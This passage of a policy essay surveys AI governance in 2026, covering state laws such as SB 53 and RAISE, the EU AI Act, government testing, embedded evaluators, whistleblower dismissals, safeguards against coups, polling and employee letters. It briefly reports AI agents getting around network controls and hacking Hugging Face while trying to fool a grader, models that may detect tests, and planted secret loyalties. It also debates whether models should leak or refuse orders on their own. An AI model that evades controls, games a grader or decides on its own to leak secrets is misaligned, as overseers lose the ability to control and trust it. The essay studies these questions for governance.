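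| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unclear for models that never go on sale | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must cover certain topics, including the danger that a model will get around its overseers during internal use. But the bill sets no safety standard, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. The public can't see developers' summaries about internal use, because the bill exempts them from the state's open-records law.

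Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and the attack on Hugging Face would be a borderline case. It injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident in the law. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its network controls, but they seem to have been trying to fool an automated grader rather than the company's staff. The law may therefore not cover the best-documented AI accident so far, which suggests that its definition is too narrow.

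The fines are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. However, New York set up a new office that can write further rules, so it may be able to respond to new dangers faster than California.

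New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and its governor signed the law on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

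Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor can see unredacted documents, must have technical expertise in frontier safety, and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, but it chooses the auditor and can redact the report before the public or state officials see it. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own plan, but doesn't certify that the models are safe. These audits could still be valuable. In July, OpenAI had good safeguards but didn't apply them to the hacking test, and an auditor might catch that kind of lapse if the company had promised to use them.

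The AI Act has much heavier fines: 3% of yearly revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and include testing the model, reducing serious risks and protecting the weights. But these duties apply only if a company places its model on the European market. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use can fall outside the rules, then adds that the rules should always apply to models with systemic risk. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never sold in Europe.

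### Tests that companies may decline

The federal government has relied on voluntary testing. Its testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a further scheme for models that are very good at hacking. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

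Officials finished the details of the White House's testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the details were still unpublished. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review would leave out open models.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the scheme is really voluntary. As 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, she thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assesses models and complained of constantly changing, ad hoc orders. The order that took Fable 5 away from its users for 18 days supports both her doubt and their complaint. Making tests both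 secret and voluntary is a poor combination, because a company with something to hide can decline them and officials can pressure a cooperative company without explaining why.

The scheme helps defenders prepare for models with strong hacking abilities, but it does very little about accidents inside a company, because the 30-day period comes just before outsiders get the model. A research model that never left the company might never enter the process.

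### Who could block a model?

Anthropic proposed going much further in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators inspect before anyone can fly in them. Every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to pass through outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights, hire people to try to break into their systems, and report incidents promptly.

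Amodei used to ask only for transparency laws, because nobody knew precisely what to test for. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary rules that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's effort and still omit the biggest risks. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. Since Mythos Preview, the danger from hacking is clear, but the danger from loss of control is much less clear, because testers still can't tell whether newer models behave well or merely detect the test.

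The proposal is stronger than the executive order in nearly every respect, since the tests would be compulsory and cover more than hacking. But it could block only deployment, and two of the four risks it covers can cause harm before then. A model can speed up AI research or break out of a test while it is still inside the company, so testing it only when it is ready for customers would be too late.

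A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would cover this gap. According to BillTrack50, a site that follows legislation, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by licensed private organisations. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to committee. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, says assessors would ask whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That leaves a lot of room for argument, because a company that expects its model to cure cancer could claim that this benefit outweighs almost any risk.

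In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both bills would override some state AI laws. An earlier House draft would have restricted state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the state laws, while Anthropic opposes replacing them with anything weaker. Anthropic's position is safer, because if Congress overrode the states and officials then made little use of their new powers, Illinois's audits might be cancelled before they start.

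The power to block models would make the government more dangerous as well as more useful. Under the House bill, the head of the department that sent the unexplained letter about Fable 5 would issue the emergency orders. Amodei wants to limit the power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction in the Pentagon dispute, so good protections would probably include a court that could hear an appeal within days, as well as published tests and written reasons.

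Private testers are another possible protection, since a president can't order them to fail a company he dislikes. But testers paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their highest grade to many securities that later collapsed. A public body that assigned testers to companies and collected the fees itself would remove much of this incentive.

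### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies, although no law requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

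OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

This is probably the best protection now available against accidents before release, because embedded evaluators can see a test while it is running. They might have noticed the agents' message board in May. But METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic lost most of its strongest evidence to redactions, so readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

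Evaluators have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. Examiners work for the state, which can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas evaluators can only advise the company and publish. Even examiners can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve concluded that the supervisors hadn't pushed the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. Evaluators will depend on somebody else to act on what they find, but a law could at least stop companies from ending evaluators' access after an unwelcome report.

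### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

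The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

These accounts may be more compatible than they sound, since a company can have a reasonable rule about confidential information and still enforce it more harshly against its critics. OpenAI evidently didn't object to METR itself, since it made METR an embedded assessor about five weeks later. But the dismissals could weaken that arrangement, because evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, who may now be more careful about what they say.

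California's whistleblower protection probably wouldn't cover such conversations. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, a group that might well include safety researchers. They must have good reason to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can then tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. The version of the Illinois law that the Senate passed has nearly the same list.

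Within these limits the protection is strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done in response. SB 53 gives less protection to an engineer without safety duties who discovers something alarming, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of lawbreaking.

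Adding approved evaluators to the list would be an easy improvement. A company could still fire someone for passing secrets to a competitor, but not for answering an evaluator's questions honestly. Whistleblowers are especially important for exposing the harms that formal reports are least likely to reveal, such as an executive ordering staff to hide a result.

### Restraining a company's own leaders

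Most of these laws assume that a developer's management wants to prevent the harm, but Forethought's safeguards against AI-enabled coups are meant to work when the chief executive is the threat.

To make secret loyalties harder to plant, the company would have different teams control different stages of training, and more than one person review all the code. It would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short string computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, and store copies in several places. This would reveal tampering after training but not a loyalty trained in from the start. Auditors would therefore also need the code, its change history and the training data.

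Forethought also wants to stop executives from privately using models without safeguards. The company could log every use of such a model, or require several people to approve it. Testers would then try, under realistic conditions, to plant a loyalty in a model or get hold of one without safeguards. Outsiders would learn what the internal models could do and how the company was using its computing power, so they could notice if a large share went to a secret purpose.

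Forethought accepts that all this would slow down ordinary research. It has more faith in measures that no one person can cancel, such as contracts that give both the government and the company a veto over particularly dangerous projects. California's law already requires developers to explain in their plans how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders. But a chief executive may be the person who authorises modifications. To make this a real safeguard, lawmakers would have to require independent approval even for changes the chief executive wants.

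### Limits on governments

The new laws barely cover governments. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a future Pentagon contract might override a state duty. The Illinois Senate's version defines a developer as a "person" and limits that word to nongovernmental bodies, so it wouldn't cover a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

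Amodei suggests several rules for governments. He would stop officials from buying Americans' data from brokers and analysing it in bulk. This would address one of the largest gaps in surveillance law, but it wouldn't prevent a government from using AI on the tax, benefit and police records it already holds. He would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as good as the AI the government was using against them. That might help protect political opponents from the abuse of minor laws, since each target could mount a competent defence, but it wouldn't help people who never learned they were under surveillance.

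He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including for police, but allow them against foreign armies. Weapons used elsewhere would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and a court or legal panel might control an off switch. These rules would hinder Davidson's simplest scenario for a presidential coup, which depends on obedient drones. Generals could fairly object to the switch because an enemy who hacked it could disarm them, but the domestic ban doesn't have this drawback.

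Forethought also says that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers mainly protects against a company with a secretly loyal model. Dividing command protects against a president or general, and would work even if every machine obeyed orders perfectly. The Pentagon has reduced its choice of suppliers by shutting out Anthropic, though that dispute was about contract terms.

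The current administration is unlikely to accept such limits. It punished a supplier for insisting on two of them, and a president can veto a bill that restricts his powers. Congress could attach conditions to a military spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto, but a majority would still have to vote for them.

### Better tools for courts and legislatures

Boaz Barak emphasizes overseers more than rules. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that AI makes an excellent inspector. A human who reads classified files remembers them, so agencies limit what inspectors may see. An agency could let an AI monitor see far more because it could erase the monitor's memory after each inspection. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of documents, because the monitor could read all of them.

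Forethought likewise wants legislatures to build their own technical expertise and members of every major party to receive information about frontier projects. Including every major party seems essential because the party out of power has the strongest motive to look for abuse.

Congress would have to choose its AI monitor carefully, because a model from the department or company under inspection could share a hidden loyalty with the systems it was checking. Any monitor would also be useless without the right records. When the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records, the main obstacle to public oversight was secrecy rather than a shortage of people to read documents. AI monitors would help most where overseers already have a legal right to more information than they can review.

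### Should models refuse unlawful orders?

Forethought wants models to follow the law, refuse to help with coups, and alert independent people if someone asks for such help. Barak thinks relying on this is a mistake. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an "AI Snowden" that decided for itself to publish secrets. In effect, the unelected company that trained the model would be making that decision.

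He also objects on practical grounds that a model on a classified network has only the information in its task, so it may be unable to detect that the task is part of a power grab, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours. Armed forces want predictable equipment, so they will push for models that refuse less.

Barak's objection is convincing against leaks but much weaker against refusals. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, and nobody regards this as the soldiers seizing power. A model doesn't need to follow the news to refuse to fire on an unarmed crowd or plant a secret loyalty in its successor. Its ignorance of current events matters more with requests that look innocent, such as legal research for a president who is testing the limits of his office, and refusals can't do much about those.

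Having models report suspicious requests is difficult because some reports would be false alarms. If government models handled ten million requests a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, overseers would get 100 false reports daily. A modest office could check that many, but 100 false leaks to the press each day would be intolerable. So it seems reasonable to train models to refuse a short, published list of orders and to send reports only to a body chosen by law. Anyone who could retrain the models could still remove the refusals.

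### Harms that no rule reaches

Laws work too slowly to stop an accident once it has begun. OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's servers for about two days, so a developer could have met the 72-hour deadline and still reported the attack after it was over. Only the company's own monitoring is fast enough, and the most lawmakers can do is require companies to use it.

American and European rules also can't bind the government that Amodei fears most. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with each other, deny them to outsiders, and require members to renounce using AI for repression. This might limit what an outsider could build, but a surveillance state that joined would have to give up its main tool of control. The measures proposed in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels would change little for people in Xinjiang.

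A rule also can't stop a leader who controls the police and the army unless people enforce it. But a clear rule could make resistance easier, since in Singh's account of coups, officers look to one another in deciding how to act. If the law banned all autonomous weapons inside the United States, every officer who saw one on the street would know that the president had broken the law and that the other officers knew it too. They could not be sure of either if the law had many exceptions.

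## What influence does the public have?

Ordinary people can put pressure on AI companies, which need customers, staff and permission to build, and on elected governments, which need votes. They have little such leverage over anonymous scammers, who need only their money. How much the public can do about AI risks therefore depends on where those risks come from. If the largest come from frontier developers and democratic governments, people have some direct leverage over the organisations responsible.

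The public can influence small actors, such as terrorists, only through somebody else, for example by asking for a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders. Foreign autocracies are nearly as hard to influence. China dropped most of its COVID restrictions in December 2022, soon after street protests, but the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, so the protests may not have been the reason. American voters have even less influence over the Chinese government than Chinese protesters do.

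### What people say they want

Americans are mostly uneasy about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose their participants at random, and in every one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The table includes three of these surveys and two other polls. One is a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The other is a poll of 3,008 registered voters from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

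| Pollster, 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
| AP-NORC, September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
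| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May and June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The last two rows show how much the wording matters. Asking people how concerned they are about something that could happen encourages them to express concern, so the 73% who did so in September don't all expect a catastrophe. Far fewer people called extinction likely. Still, opinion has clearly become more negative. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and the ratio is now more than five to one.

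In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill says Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Those people could include a president or a chief executive, so the finding doesn't show that Americans fear small actors most. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

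Americans also disagree with President Donald Trump about AI priorities. He opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that slightly less than half of adults considered competition with China a very important aim for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

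People in many other countries feel better about AI than Americans do. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. An American government that wanted other countries to slow down might therefore have to persuade these more positive publics.

### Does AI change how people vote?

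In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not choose AI. Jain's title says these voters don't care, but some of them may expect extinction to be far off or doubt that any candidate could prevent it. The AP-NORC poll gives some support to the second explanation, since 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between the parties.

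The November 2026 midterms were a partial test of the public's influence, because both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily on them. They spent through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

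More than a quarter of that money went to a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network did not get a nominee who opposed regulation.

Leading the Future also failed in the competitive November race where it spent the most. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that it was a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Public First therefore overstated the results when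 it described them as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Overall win rates can be misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry's committees give small sums to many candidates who are certain to win, which makes the committees look powerful. White thinks much of their influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The day after the election, she counted twelve competitive races with results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine. But crypto companies supplied about $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent, so her count is weaker evidence about AI than about crypto.

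The industry has at least changed how it campaigns. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), its committees were adopting new tactics by late October because of a backlash in both parties, and Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. It's too early to know whether the election will change the law, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. The companies could also spend far more in the next election.

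### State laws

State legislatures have done more than Congress to turn public concern into rules for frontier developers, and they have kept their power to do so despite several attempts to remove it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress still want a federal law that would override parts of them.

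The Senate vote was a defeat for the technology companies that wanted the ban, but public fear of AI disasters was only part of the reason. Governors and attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their powers, and other opponents worried about children and musicians. Lawmakers who want strict rules for frontier models have needed allies with different concerns.

State lawmakers have also started to work together. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents, including AI agents hacking real companies, "a warning shot to us all". Yet New York's law was weakened during negotiations, which shows that the industry can still influence a bill after most of the public has stopped paying attention.

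### Towns that refused data centres

Opponents of data centres have had the clearest success. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one of the results went against them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where five communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright and four others banned any that used more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

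The issue also featured in larger races. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat, called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to a data-centre tax break that may cost the state as much as $3.3 billion. The state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had wanted a temporary halt to construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The candidates also campaigned on many other things, so their victories don't show how many votes the issue won them.

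These campaigns work partly because a data centre has to be built somewhere, and the people who live there often have a legal say. But the voters were mainly worried about electricity, water, noise and land. A ban in Piqua doesn't stop a company from building in another town, make its models safer, or affect a criminal who already has a model on his computer. If enough places refused, developers would have to slow down or move abroad, and moving to an autocracy could make the danger worse. Local bans are therefore a poor way to control what a developer does, although they show that organised residents can block something a rich company wants.

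### Customers, courts and protesters

Customers have sometimes made AI companies reverse a decision within days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it quickly restored the older model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o again six months later. Customers had pushed for a product they liked, and bringing it back did little for safety, since GPT-4o's flattery had caused trouble in April 2025.

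A better example of public influence came after OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in February 2026. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest, and it rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. Within days OpenAI amended the contract to rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the deal. Switching helped because a rival had a different policy and the dispute was public. People can't respond to an internal test they never hear about, and a company that earned most of its money from governments would have less reason to listen to consumers.

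Lawsuits over identifiable harms have changed what companies do. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, faced similar suits and stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

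Lawsuits work much less well for the dangers that dominate the dispute over frontier developers. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a court can't properly compensate people for the loss of their democracy. Public officials can sometimes act earlier. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and objections from civic groups, OpenAI abandoned a plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Outside pressure probably helped to change this decision about who controls a frontier developer.

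Street protests against frontier AI have achieved less than opposition to data centres. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI, but it continued to do so. Data-centre opponents have done better largely because a town can refuse a building permit, whereas nobody needs a permit to train a model.

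### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees have leverage that the rest of the public lacks, because they know what their company is doing and it would struggle without them. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in a letter that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. Some states have since protected whistleblowers at AI companies.

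Staff don't always use their power to restrain a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. This is good evidence that employees could force a frontier developer to change course, but they used that power to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him.

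In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories were anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly 1,000. Another group of technology workers went further, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, and demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies.

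The letter warned that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same limits as Anthropic, but Fortune (2026) wrote that the deal OpenAI then signed seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. So the letter failed to keep the companies to a common position. It may have contributed to the amendment that followed, but OpenAI was losing customers at the same time, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

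Google employees pressed the company again in April, when more than 560 of them, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking it to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They argued that employees would have no way of knowing about harmful uses of Google's AI on classified systems. Google was reportedly close to a deal for classified work at the time.

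An earlier campaign at Google was more successful. In 2018, about 4,000 employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, so the concessions employees win may not last.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second big letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 28, 2026), instead asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI research. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want a neutral, government-backed system that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone.

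The signatories included some of the most powerful people in the industry, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By that evening, 1,134 people had signed, fewer than a quarter of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. Employees presumably found it easier to sign a letter that their leaders had also signed. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

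Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz notes that senior people were much more likely to sign, and that xAI was conspicuously absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

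OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape its wording. The letter is therefore partly an example of companies lobbying the government, and only partly of staff restraining their employers. It focuses on AI research advancing beyond human control and doesn't address the danger that a company's leaders or the government might abuse their power.

The letter won some support in Congress. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Altman also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. But Trump remained opposed to a slowdown, and his agreement with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers fell well short of the letter's requests. OpenAI's pauses in August and September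 aren't good evidence that the letter worked, because its models' behaviour was a more immediate cause.

### When organisations need fewer people

Most of the public's influence depends on companies and governments needing people. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and the board gave in because the company would have been nearly worthless without them. The same threat would achieve much less if AI could do their work, and Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026.

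Employees may not lose their leverage gradually as AI takes over their work. Suppose AI does 90% of a company's research and 100 people check and direct the rest. Each of them might be harder to replace than an ordinary researcher is today, so a few resignations could stop the project. They would lose their leverage only when the company no longer needed them. But even before then, executives would have fewer people to win over, and a small team is easier to select for loyalty.

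Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less by ignoring everyone else, even without a coup. Some oil states are a rough precedent, because rulers who live on oil money can afford to tax people lightly and give them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a state depends less on its citizens' work.

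The usual reply is that AI also makes citizens more capable, which is the part of Barak's case for wide distribution that most directly concerns ordinary people. A resident can use a model to summarise a long planning application for a data centre and draft an objection, and a small newspaper can use one to search thousands of pages of government spending records. So far, relatively few people use AI this way. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the midterms, and 10% to help decide how to vote.

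These tools could be very useful, but they mainly help people find things out and make their case. A union with excellent AI lawyers still can't hold an effective strike if the employer doesn't need its members. An unemployed person's vote, however, counts as much as anyone else's, so elections would matter more as strikes and resignations became less effective. It would also become more important to protect elections from a leader who wanted to ignore the result.

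Over the next five years, employees of AI companies will probably lose leverage before the general public does, because their research is among the first work the companies are trying to automate. Governments will still need most of their taxpayers and officials for some time. If researchers want permanent rights for outside evaluators or stronger protection for colleagues who speak up, they have a better chance of getting them while their employers still need their work.
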